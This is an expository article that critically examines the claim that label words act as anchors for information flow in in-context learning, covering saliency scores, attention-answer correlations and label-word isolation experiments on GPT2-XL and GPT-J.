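# Label words as anchors for information flow in in-context learning

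## Few-shot prompts, attention and the label-word claim

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Sentence classification is one of its simplest forms. The prompt shows a few texts, each followed by the name of its class, and ends with a new text; the model continues with a class name. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, put forward an account of how the examples affect the answer. They claim that the early layers of the model gather the content of each example at the word that names its class, and that the later layers take the answer from there. Their template for sentiment analysis gives prompts of this form:

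```
Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: Positive
Review: The plot goes nowhere and takes its time. Sentiment: Negative
Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:
```

The right continuation is "Positive".

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, made up of a text, format tokens and a label word. The format tokens are the fixed parts of the template, "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The label word names the demonstration's class, and its place in the sequence is the label position. Each label word in Wang and colleagues' data is a single label token, except "Abbreviation", which the model splits into pieces; they use the first piece. The colon just before a label word is the forerunner token, a term from *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language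 Models* (2024). The colon that ends the prompt is the target position, where the model predicts the label of the new text.

The target position is thus the same kind of token as the forerunner tokens. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so at the colon in each earlier "Sentiment:", one token before the label word, it has already predicted the label. A good prediction there depends on the review's sentiment, so the colon is the most obvious place besides the label word to look for the review's content.

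### Hidden states, attention and the causal mask

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture as a series of additions. The model starts with one vector per token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other positions to this vector, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on that position alone. Information from the first review can therefore reach other positions only through attention. The label's own identity doesn't have to come from another position, because the embedding of "Positive" is at the label position from the start.

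Attention works through three vectors that the model computes from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the model compares the query at *i* with the key at each permitted position *j* and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. It then adds up the values with those weights, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$, and a learned matrix converts the sum into an update to the hidden state at *i*. Keys thus help to decide where attention goes, and values decide what it brings back. A label position could in principle hold one fact in its key and another in its value. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, argue for just such a split in three recent models, with the class of the preceding sentence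 in the key and the label's identity in the value.

An attention head carries out this procedure once. Each layer has many heads, each with its own learned matrices, and adds up their outputs. GPT-J, one of the two models Wang and colleagues mainly studied, has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers.

The condition *m* ≤ *i* in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the prompt above, "Positive" can attend to all of the first demonstration but nothing after it. "Negative" can attend to both demonstrations, including the first label, so its hidden state may carry information about both. Neither label position can receive information from the new review, so a different review would leave the hidden states at both labels unchanged. Wang and colleagues use this property later in their paper, when they compute the hidden states at label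 words once and reuse them for many test items.

Information can also travel in stages over several layers. One head may carry the sentiment of the first review from its words to the colon, a head in a later layer may carry it from the colon to "Positive", and a head in a still later layer may carry it from "Positive" to the target position. The architecture doesn't require this route, because the target position comes last and can attend directly to every word of both reviews in every layer. Whether trained models pass information through the label words is an empirical question.

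### The gathering claim and the reading claim

Wang and colleagues call label words "anchors" and hypothesize that they play a role in two stages. In shallow layers, label words "gather the information of demonstrations to form semantic representations for ...". In deep layers, the model "extracts the information from label words" to form its answer.

A footnote in the paper defines shallow layers as those closer to the input and deep layers as those closer to the output. Deep layers include those around the midpoint, for example layers 25 to 48 of the 48 in GPT2-XL. The footnote gives no matching range for "shallow"; by elimination it would be layers 1 to 24, although the paper's main blocking experiment compares only the first five layers with the last five. These loose definitions make later results harder to interpret. Gao and Gao find that, in models of 28 to 36 layers, attention heads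 write a sentence's class into the label position in layers 10 to 23. Because that band straddles the midpoint, the result could support the claim that label words gather information, or count against the claim that they do so in shallow layers.

The phrase "the information of demonstrations" is also vague. It could mean that a label position holds the class of the preceding text, or that it holds much more detail about the text's content. The label's identity would not count as a finding, because it is already present at that position before the first layer runs.

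Neither claim, as worded, rules out other sources. The model could gather content at colons as well as label words, and draw on both. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues go further. They justify a method for compressing prompts by saying that predictions "primarily rely on label word activations", and they include one comparison to illustrate that the label positions hold most of the demonstration information. These claims are about how much label words matter relative to other positions, so they need stronger evidence than the two hypotheses do.

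### Models, datasets and prompts

The main model is GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues chose it because it fitted their hardware and performed decently at in-context learning. They added GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, from the blocking experiments onwards. They used four classification datasets, with one demonstration per class in each prompt. The accuracies below are for unmodified GPT2-XL on these prompts, and the last column gives the expected accuracy of guessing uniformly among the labels.

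| Dataset | Task | Label words | Classes | GPT2-XL accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment | Positive, Negative | 2 | 61.3% | 50% |
| TREC | type of question | Abbreviation, Entity, Description, Person, Location, Number | 6 | 57.6% | 16.7% |
| AGNews | news topic | World, Sports, Business, Technology | 4 | 73.3% | 25% |
| EmoC | emotion in a dialogue | Others, Happy, Sad, Angry | 4 | 15.4% | 25% |

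The other templates follow the pattern of the sentiment prompt, with "Question:" and "Answer Type:" for TREC, "Article:" and "Answer:" for AGNews, and "Dialogue:" and "Emotion:" for EmoC. For each dataset, the demonstrations come from the training set and 1,000 items come from the test set, with results averaged over five random seeds. The 1,000 TREC items must include repeats, since the paper elsewhere gives the size of that test set as 500. In the blocking experiments, all test items under a given seed share the same demonstrations, so the averages cover only five draws of demonstrations per dataset, which is not many if the choice of examples matters. A repetition with two demonstrations per class gave much the same patterns.

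The accuracy column shows that the model scores eleven points above chance on SST-2 and below chance on EmoC. This doesn't invalidate the experiments, because most of them measure how far an intervention changes the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. But the results then describe how demonstrations push these models towards an answer, which is not always the same as how a model solves the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only classification, not generation or prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning, and worked mainly with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

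### Presence, use and exclusive storage

Assessing the anchor account involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a demonstration's content is present at the label position, whether the model uses it there to produce the answer, and whether the model depends on that position alone or could use the same content from other positions just as well.

Presence is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether the preceding review was positive. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that property. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that this doesn't show whether the original model uses the information. Hidden states can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which remains from earlier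 processing and which no later computation uses.

A probe can decode information that a model doesn't use, or miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately decoded the count from the hidden states at the objects' positions, yet replacing those states no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the same positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. For similar reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

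Probe results and attention weights are correlational evidence, because both come from observing the model without intervening on it. If the target position attends more to "Positive" whenever the model answers "Positive", the attention may be producing the answer, or an earlier computation may be causing both. Gradients are slightly closer to an intervention, since they estimate the effect of a very small change without making it.

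Evidence that a model uses some information comes from intervening on the model. In a necessity test, the experimenter damages or removes something and checks whether the behaviour breaks. In a sufficiency test, the experimenter starts with a run in which the behaviour is already broken, restores one thing, and checks whether the behaviour returns. Activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another, can be used for either test. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that neither result implies the other. They explain this with logic gates, and their explanation also applies to the sentiment prompt.

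If the sentiment of the first review is available at both the colon and "Positive", and the target position can get it from either, then damaging the label position leaves the answer intact. The label word would therefore seem not to matter in a necessity test. It would seem to matter in a sufficiency test, because restoring the label position in a broken run recovers the answer. The results are reversed if the model must combine the review's sentiment, taken from the colon, with the label's identity, taken from "Positive". Damaging either position then breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. An experimenter who ran only one kind of test could misread both cases.

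Each kind of test can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In one study, the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a necessity test would have badly understated the original component's role. A necessity test can also overstate a component's role. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing a hidden state with zeros or noise can put the model in a condition that never occurs with ordinary text, and the behaviour may break for that reason alone. Damage to label positions therefore needs to be compared with equal damage elsewhere. Sufficiency tests can succeed trivially. If two prompts differ only in their label words, copying the keys and values at the label positions, in every layer, from one run into the other changes the answer completely. Gao and Gao show that this would happen in any transformer,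 because the rest of the two prompts is identical. Only patches restricted to some layers, or to keys or values alone, provide evidence about a particular model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls for combined evidence that patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it and the effect carries over to examples outside the original set.

Exclusive storage is the hardest of the three claims to show, and taken literally it is false. Attention copies information without erasing it, so after a head has carried a review's sentiment to the label position, the colon and the words of the review still hold what they held before. A better claim to test is that the model depends only on the label positions when it forms the answer. There are several other candidate positions. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* reports that forerunner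 tokens encode the text better than label words do. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), template tokens and stopwords, a group that includes punctuation, had the greatest direct effect on performance, and content words affected performance through them. Under the summary-point hypothesis, models likewise store a summary of the preceding text at punctuation marks. All of this is compatible with the gathering and reading claims.

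To show that the model depends only on label positions, an experimenter would need to find that its answer stays the same when only those positions are available and changes when only those positions are removed. The change would still be ambiguous, because removing a label position removes the class name along with any information the model gathered there.

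## What gradients and attention weights show

The first evidence for the anchor account comes from observing the model without changing it. Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive the loss is to each attention weight, and the results led them to the gathering and reading claims. To validate the reading claim, they measured how closely the target position's attention to the label words tracks the model's answer.

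### The saliency score

Their sensitivity measure is a form of saliency, a technique that Simonyan and colleagues described in 2013 for image classifiers. Take two positions in layer *l*, where position *i* attends to an earlier position *j*. The saliency score of the pair is

$$I_l(i,j) = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)}\right|$$

$A_{h,l}(i,j)$ is the weight that head *h* gives to position *j* when it updates position *i*. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the classification task, for example cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the correct label. The fraction is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the attention weight changes.

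The product of a weight and its gradient estimates what the weight contributes to the loss. Treat the loss as a function of a single attention weight *a* and hold everything else constant. A first-order Taylor expansion then estimates the loss at zero weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) \approx \mathcal{L}(a) - a\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

Suppose one head at the target position gives "Positive" an attention weight of 0.2, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is −1.5. The product is −0.3, so deleting the weight should raise the loss by about 0.3 nats. This means the weight helps the model predict the correct label.

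The deletion is slightly artificial because a head's weights normally sum to one. If a head stopped attending to "Positive", it would attend more to something else. The gradient, however, is calculated as if each weight could change independently. Wang and colleagues' later blocking experiments delete weights in the same way, but in large groups.

If a second head in the same layer has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of +3.0, its product is +0.3, so the two products sum to zero and the saliency score is zero. Yet deleting either head's weight alone would change the loss by about 0.3 nats. Zero is the correct first-order estimate of the change in loss if both heads stop attending from *i* to *j*, but it hides that each head uses the connection. Taking absolute values before summing would give 0.6. Wang and colleagues also tried this and report quite similar results, so cancellation between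 heads probably doesn't explain their findings. *METER* (2026), a study of causal reasoning in language models that adopts their method, also takes the absolute value for each head.

The absolute value removes the sign in either version. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026), which applies similar scores to the steps of a model's reasoning, does this to measure the size of an influence regardless of its direction. For label words, the direction matters because in a sentiment prompt with one demonstration per class, one of the two label words is always the wrong answer, and attention to it can have a high score because it pushes the model towards a mistake.

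Saliency scores also overlap heavily with attention weights. A weight close to zero gives a low score unless its gradient is very large. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) compared maps of the two on reasoning problems, and the maps looked very similar whether or not the model answered correctly. Agreement between saliency and attention therefore supports the anchor account less than agreement between two independent measurements would.

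### Three averages over pairs of positions

Wang and colleagues reduce each layer's scores to three averages. With $p_1, \dots, p_C$ for the label positions and *q* for the target position, they are:

- $S_{wp}$, text to label words: the mean score of all pairs in which a label position attends to any earlier position.
- $S_{pq}$, label words to target: the mean score of the pairs in which *q* attends to a label position.
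- $S_{ww}$, everything else: the mean score of all remaining pairs of a position and an earlier one.

The shortened prompt "good : Positive bad : Negative fine :" has eight tokens and shows how the averages work. The labels are at positions 3 and 6, and the target is at position 8. Of the 28 pairs, seven count towards $S_{wp}$, two towards $S_{pq}$ and 19 towards $S_{ww}$. The table gives invented scores for the three positions that matter most.

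| Attending position | good | : | Positive | bad | : | Negative | fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.04 | 0.10 | | | | | |
| Negative | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | | |
| final colon | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The first two rows sum to 0.35, so $S_{wp}$ = 0.35/7 = 0.05. The target's scores for the two label words sum to 0.04, so $S_{pq}$ = 0.04/2 = 0.02. Its other five scores sum to 0.10, and if the 14 pairs outside the table add 0.09, then $S_{ww}$ = (0.10 + 0.09)/19 = 0.01.

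On SST-2, AGNews, TREC and EmoC, Wang and colleagues found that in shallow layers $S_{wp}$, the average flow from the text to the label words, is high, and $S_{pq}$, the average flow from the label words to the target position, is low. $S_{wp}$ gradually decays with depth, and $S_{pq}$ becomes the largest of the three measures in deep layers. Both usually exceed $S_{ww}$, the average of the remaining flow between words. They interpret this as information collecting in the label words in shallow layers and being extracted from them at the target position in deep layers.

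Averages like $S_{wp}$ can also hide which tokens the flow comes from. $S_{wp}$ measures flow from the "text part", which Wang and colleagues define as every token before a label word, including format tokens, earlier demonstrations and earlier labels. In the toy example, only 0.06 of the $S_{wp}$ score of 0.35 comes from "good" and "bad" to their own labels, while the colons contribute 0.24 and the earlier label 0.05. A high $S_{wp}$ could mean that label words collect the content of reviews, or that they copy from the colon beside them.

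There is also no separate curve for colons or line breaks. In the toy prompt, the target's average score for the two earlier colons is 0.025, higher than its 0.02 for the label words. The three averages would not show this, because $S_{ww}$ averages the colons' scores with many scores near zero. If a review's sentiment travels from its words to the colon, then to the label word and then to the target, the first step counts toward $S_{ww}$ and only the second counts toward $S_{wp}$.

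A fairer test would compare label words with the other positions that the target can attend to. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) comes closer with a saliency map of one middle layer, where the target's highest scores are for the demonstrations' answers.

### What the architecture guarantees

Part of the pattern in the curves would appear in any transformer, trained or not. The argument in this subsection is reasoning from the architecture and doesn't depend on measurements:

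1. The loss compares the correct label with the model's prediction at the target position *q*. That prediction depends only on the hidden state at *q* after the last layer.
2. In the last layer, the attention weights of position *i* affect only the update to position *i*. The feed-forward block and the final output step then treat each position separately.
3. Changing the last-layer attention weights of any position other than *q* therefore leaves the prediction exactly as it was, so the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is zero.
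4. Every pair in $S_{wp}$ has a label position as its attending position, and no label position is *q*. So $S_{wp}$ is exactly zero in the last layer.

One layer earlier, the gradient can be non-zero, because what a label position receives there can still reach *q*, though only through the last layer's attention. In GPT2-XL, information that arrives at a label position in layer 10 can reach the target through any of 38 later layers, and information that arrives in layer 46 through only two. Some decline towards the output is therefore expected whatever the model has learned.

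The architecture forces the curve to end at zero, but its shape before that also depends on training. If $S_{wp}$ falls to a low level by the middle of the network, information that reaches the label positions later has little effect on the answer, even though the target could still use it in many of the remaining layers. To separate this early drop from the built-in decline, one could draw the same curve for text flowing into other positions, such as colons or arbitrary words, since those curves must also end at zero. An untrained copy of the model would give another baseline.

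The dominance of $S_{pq}$ in the deepest layers is also weak evidence for the reading claim, even when compared with $S_{ww}$, because it can occur without label words being special. Consider a prompt of 100 tokens with label words at positions 40 and 80. Of its 4,950 pairs, 118 count towards $S_{wp}$, two towards $S_{pq}$ and 4,830 towards $S_{ww}$. In the last layer, only pairs with *q* as the attending position can have non-zero scores. These include both $S_{pq}$ pairs but only 97 of the $S_{ww}$ pairs. If they all had the same saliency, $S_{pq}$ would still be about 50 times $S_{ww}$ and make up 98% of the total of the three averages.

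There is a smaller effect at the other end, in the first layer, where the value at "Positive" comes from the word's embedding and position. The target can get from it the fact that "Positive" occurred, but nothing about the review. In any model, the target can get information about the review from the label word only after an earlier layer has gathered it there.

In shallow layers, text-to-label scores exceed the average for other pairs, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. This suggests that label positions receive something the model later uses. It is the most useful part of the saliency evidence, though what the label positions receive may come from a colon or an earlier label.

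### How well gradients predict interventions

A gradient describes how the loss changes near a weight's current value, but deleting the weight may move it far from that value. Suppose a model's loss depends on a single attention weight *a* through $\log(1 + e^{-10a})$. At *a* = 0.5, the loss is 0.007 and the gradient is −0.067. Multiplying the weight by the size of the gradient gives an estimated rise of 0.033 nats if the weight is deleted. But the loss at *a* = 0 is $\log 2$, or 0.693, so the actual rise is 0.686, about twenty times the estimate. The weight looks unimportant because the model is already confident at *a* = 0.5, so small changes to the weight barely affect the loss.

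*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also notes that a first-order score is small when the gradient is close to zero, even if the component matters a lot. One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the original value and its replacement. With enough points, this method would recover the full 0.686 in this example.

Researchers accept the cruder estimate mainly because it takes much less computation. GPT2-XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so a 100-token prompt involves nearly six million attention weights between different positions. Deleting them one at a time would take a separate run of the model for each weight, whereas a single backward pass gives all the gradients.

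Recent tests of accuracy mostly concern attribution patching, a substitute for activation patching that multiplies a gradient by the difference between a component's values in two runs. Apart from the sign, each product in the saliency formula is the same calculation with zero as the second value. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with real patches of attention heads and neurons on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each case, the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, was between 7% (Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task) and 69% (Pythia-410M on factual recall). For GPT-2 it was 18% on one task and 44% on another.

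The estimates are better at identifying important heads than at measuring their effects. On the task where GPT-2's error was 18%, the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The gradient-based ranking recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads on that task, but it ranked 27th a head that was 7th by true effect. Across all heads, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) was between 0.35 and 0.72, depending on the model and task.

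Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, and little of it to non-linearity at the component itself. An attention head's output is exactly linear in its attention weights, so any error in Wang and colleagues' scores must come from the same layer's feed-forward block and from later layers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested an obvious possible source, layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's hidden states, and found that removing it from GPT-2 Small made gradient estimates no more accurate.

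Wang and colleagues used 1,000 test items per dataset, but averaging over many prompts would solve the problem only if the errors were random. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that they are not. In a small example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another. Errors this consistent can be corrected, and after measuring true effects on a few prompts, Zhang and colleagues cut the error in average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%. Two of the three authors also wrote the previous study, so the two results are not fully independent.

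Outside language models, gradient estimates can fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested a model that turns images and written instructions into robot actions, and found no significant correlation between the gradient estimates and the measured effects of patching (r = 0.089). For one kind of altered instruction, the gradients predicted the largest positive effect, but the true effect was negative.

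None of these tests deletes single attention weights in a few-shot classification prompt, so the size of the error in the anchor curves is unknown. A large gap between two averages would probably remain despite errors of this kind. Small differences and the exact layer at which two curves cross are less reliable. A fairly easy check would be to delete a random sample of weights from each of the three sets and compare the results with the estimates.

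### Attention to the label words and the model's answer

If the model gets its answer from the label words, the target position should attend more to "Positive" when the model is about to answer "Positive". To test this, Wang and colleagues added up the attention weights of all heads in a layer and used the target position's attention to each label word as that label's score. They then checked how well the scores predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

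The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC-ROC. It is the probability that the score for a label is higher in a random case where the model chooses that label than in a random case where it chooses a different one. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the cases perfectly. Suppose the target's attention to "Positive" is 0.30, 0.22 and 0.09 on three prompts that the model labels "Positive", and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08 on three that it labels "Negative". If each prompt in the first group is paired with each in the second, the first group's prompt has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

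Wang and colleagues found that the AUC-ROC, averaged over the four datasets, approaches 0.8 in the deep layers of both GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They chose this measure because it depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all the attention weights by a constant doesn't change it. This is useful because the effect of an attention weight also depends on the size of the vector it multiplies. The measure also works when a model predicts one label much more often than another.

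The causal mask strengthens this evidence because it prevents the label positions from attending to the test item, which comes after them. With the same demonstrations, the keys and values at those positions are therefore identical for every test item. When the model answers two items differently, the label positions can contribute directly to that difference only through how strongly the target position attends to them. Attention weights unrelated to the answer would have been strong evidence against the claim that the target position draws information from the label words.

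But an earlier computation may cause both the attention to the label word and the model's answer. By the middle layers, the model may already have computed the answer at the target position from the new review, and the query there could then resemble the key at the word "Positive". Wang and colleagues also give no AUC-ROC for attention to other positions, so attention to the colon before "Positive", for example, might predict the answer just as well.

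Researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get equivalent predictions, and concluded that attention doesn't provide a robust explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that it does in certain cases. In 2020 Pruthi and colleagues trained models with a penalty for attending to chosen words, and the models still used those words while giving them little attention. Other researchers argued that saliency methods should be used instead to find which input words matter, although these methods have the weaknesses described above.

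Much of that debate was about whether attention identifies the important *words* in recurrent networks with one attention layer. Wang and colleagues' claim is different, because by layer 40 the position of "Positive" may hold much more information than the word itself. The point that a high weight alone doesn't prove influence still applies, and Wang and colleagues address it by changing attention at the label positions in their blocking and re-weighting experiments.

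Newer models show a comparable pattern on a different task. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gave five models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, example texts marked with quality scores. It then correlated each example's score with the attention it received from the newly generated text. The average correlations were between 0.29 and 0.43. The highest single-layer values, 0.46 to 0.71, all occurred between about 70% and 85% of the way through the network. This supports the idea that later layers attend selectively to relevant examples. The study measured attention to whole examples, so it can't show whether the label word is special.

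### A running sum of correlations

To summarise how the relationship builds up over layers, Wang and colleagues add the excess of each layer's AUC-ROC over 0.5, up to layer *l*, and divide by the total for all *N* layers:

$$R_l = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l} (\mathrm{AUCROC}_i - 0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\mathrm{AUCROC}_i - 0.5)}$$

The paper interprets $R_l$ as the proportion of the prediction that the first *l* layers contribute, because each hidden state accumulates the results of all earlier layers. $R_l$ stays close to zero in shallow layers and rises mainly in the middle and deep ones.

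The accumulation is real, but the sum doesn't measure it. In a four-layer model with AUC-ROC values of 0.50, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.80, the excesses over 0.5 are 0, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30, which gives $R_l$ values of 0, 0.08, 0.50 and 1. By this measure, the last layer contributes half of the prediction. But layer 3 may have settled the answer, and layer 4 may attend to the same label word again without changing the output. In that case, $R_l$ counts the same correlation twice, and deleting layer 4's attention to the label words would leave every answer intact. $R_l$ also reaches 1 in the last layer regardless of how much the label words matter. It is a reasonable description only of where in the network attention and output are correlated.

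The flat start in AUC-ROC is also partly due to the architecture. In the first layer, the query at the target position depends only on the embedding of the final colon and its place in the prompt, and the keys at the label words are the same for all test items. In each head, the ratio of attention on "Positive" to attention on "Negative" can therefore change with the length of the new review but not with its wording. The review also affects the total attention on the label words, but first-layer attention still has almost no way to favour the right label, so any transformer should give an AUC-ROC near 0.5 in that layer.

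### Distances between label keys

Wang and colleagues also used the keys at the label positions to predict which classes a model will confuse. The idea follows from the attention formula. For a single head, the denominators cancel and

$$\log\frac{A(q,p_i)}{A(q,p_j)} = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{k}_{p_i}-\mathbf{k}_{p_j})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where **q** is the query at the target position and each **k** is the key at a label position. If two label words have nearly the same key, the target will attend to them almost equally for any query. If attention to the label words decides the answer, the model should struggle to tell those two classes apart.

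If two labels' keys differ in a direction along which the queries hardly vary, the difference favours one label by nearly the same amount for every test item, so it doesn't help to separate the items. Wang and colleagues therefore found the ten directions in which the target's queries vary most across the test set. They projected each key onto these directions, multiplied each result by the standard deviation of the queries in that direction, and joined the results from all heads. The predicted separation of two classes is the distance between their adjusted keys, divided by the largest distance for any pair of classes. The results were similar with 5 to 200 directions.

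They measured the actual separation between two classes by how well the model's output probabilities distinguish the test questions in one class from those in the other, again as an AUC-ROC. They did this for GPT2-XL on the full TREC test set, where the model confuses some pairs of classes badly and others very little. The key distances correctly predicted that the model would confuse Description and Entity the most. The predictions were also reasonably good for two other pairs that the model confuses, Entity with Abbreviation and Description with Abbreviation.

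This is a stricter test than the attention correlation in one respect, because the keys at the label positions are in place before the model reads a test question and so can't be a consequence of its answer. But the comparison rests on two heatmaps covering 15 pairs of classes. The similar keys and the confusion between classes could also have a common cause, since "Description" and "Entity" are vague names for overlapping kinds of question. A model could give the two words similar keys because of what they mean, and separately find the questions hard to tell apart.

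The result fits the reading claim, since we would expect it if the choice between labels depends on how well the target's query matches their keys. It is much weaker evidence for gathering, because the keys may reflect the label words alone. Repeating the analysis with the demonstration questions removed and the label words left in place would help to show whether they do. If the distances still predicted the same confusions, the content of the demonstrations would have played no part in the result.

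## Blocking and re-weighting attention at label words

To test whether label words gather information from the text before them, Wang and colleagues blocked attention from the label words to all earlier tokens. Later they trained multipliers for the target position's attention to the label words. This raised accuracy, which they took as further support for the idea that label words act as anchors.

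### How isolation works

For each label position *p*, Wang and colleagues set every attention weight $A_l(p,i)$ with *i* < *p* to zero in the chosen layers, which they call isolating the label words. The weights of other positions are unchanged, so the target position can still attend to the label words and to the rest of the prompt.

Suppose that in the prompt "good : Positive bad : Negative fine :", one head's attention weights from "Negative" are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 on the five tokens before it, and 0.1 on itself. Isolation sets the first five weights to zero and leaves the last at 0.1. An appendix defines the attention matrix as the output of the softmax, and the paper mentions no rescaling, so the head would add 0.1 times the label's own value vector instead of a weighted average of all six value vectors.

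The usual alternative is to set the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the remaining weights still sum to one. If a label word were isolated this way, its attention weight on itself would be 1. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context leads models to wrong answers, uses this method to block attention.

Without rescaling, some information about the context still gets through, because the label's attention weight on itself depends on how its score compares with those of the earlier tokens. Rescaling removes this information but makes every head copy the label's own value at full strength, including heads that normally do almost nothing at that position. Both methods give the label position an unusual update, and later layers may handle it badly for that reason alone.

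Isolation also cuts the label word off from all earlier tokens at once (the review, the colon next to the label, and the other demonstrations and their labels), so it can't show which of these the label word depends on.

When Wang and colleagues isolate the label words in layers 1 to 5 of GPT2-XL, those words can still gather content in the remaining 43 layers, where attention works normally. A large effect therefore means that later gathering doesn't make up for what the label words missed early on, though some gathering may still happen in the later layers.

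### Label loyalty and word loyalty

Wang and colleagues measure the damage by comparing the altered model with the intact one. Label loyalty is the share of test items on which the two predict the same label. Word loyalty compares the five words that each model considers most probable as the next word, using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|V \cap V'|}{|V \cup V'|}$$

Suppose the intact model's top five words are "Positive", "Negative", "Good", "Great" and "Bad", and the altered model's are "Positive", "Negative", "Good", "The" and "A". The lists share three of seven distinct words, so the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. If only one word had been replaced, the similarity would be 4/6, or 0.67. Rank within each list doesn't affect the similarity, so losing the intact model's first choice lowers it no more than losing its fifth.

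Neither measure depends on the correct answer, so an intervention that lowers loyalty can raise or lower accuracy. Label loyalty stays above zero even when an intervention destroys all useful information. A model that guessed uniformly among the labels would still agree with the intact model on half the SST-2 items and a sixth of the TREC items, and on 29% on average across the four datasets.

### Results for early and late layers

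Isolating the label words in the first five layers markedly affected both GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating random non-label words, made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that the gathering of information at label words in shallow layers is important for in-context learning.

They also varied the number of isolated layers. Isolating layers at the input end still had a large effect, while isolating layers at the output end had a negligible one, even with more layers isolated. The results were very similar with two demonstrations per class (four in total for SST-2, twelve for TREC and eight for each of the other two datasets).

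Another test used a larger model, LLaMA-33B, on SST-2 with the labels "A" and "B" in place of "Positive" and "Negative". GPT2-XL and GPT-J perform close to chance with such labels, but LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% accuracy with eight demonstrations per class. Isolating the label words in the first five layers again had a larger effect than isolating them in the last five or isolating other words.

This is better evidence than the main experiment because the intact model solves the task, so the intervention disturbs a working process. Also, "A" is unrelated to sentiment, so the model has to learn from the demonstrations which label goes with which kind of review. Some record of that pairing must reach the target position, and the label positions are a natural place for it.

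But when labels repeat, isolation also removes a signal that some label has occurred twice. In Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 36 layers, Gao and Gao found sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9, counted from zero, that attend from each label word to earlier copies of the same word. These heads produce the signal, which makes heads in later layers attend more to the label positions. On prompts with repeated labels, disabling the sixteen heads reduced the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, by 0.28 nats.

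If LLaMA-33B has similar heads, isolating its label words in the first five layers would disable some of those heads. The answers could then change even if the label words had gathered no information from the reviews in those layers. This explanation doesn't apply to the main experiment, where each label occurs only once.

### Why the last five layers are a poor comparison

In any transformer, blocking attention at label positions in the final layer can't change the answer, because no later layer uses the result. The gradients there are zero for the same reason.

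Isolating the label words in the four layers before the last should also have little effect, because what they gather there has few later layers in which to reach the target. Isolation in layers 44 to 48 of GPT2-XL also leaves intact everything the label words gathered in the first 43. We therefore expect early isolation to have a larger effect than late isolation in almost any model that uses its label positions at all, whether they gather content in layer 3 or in layer 25.

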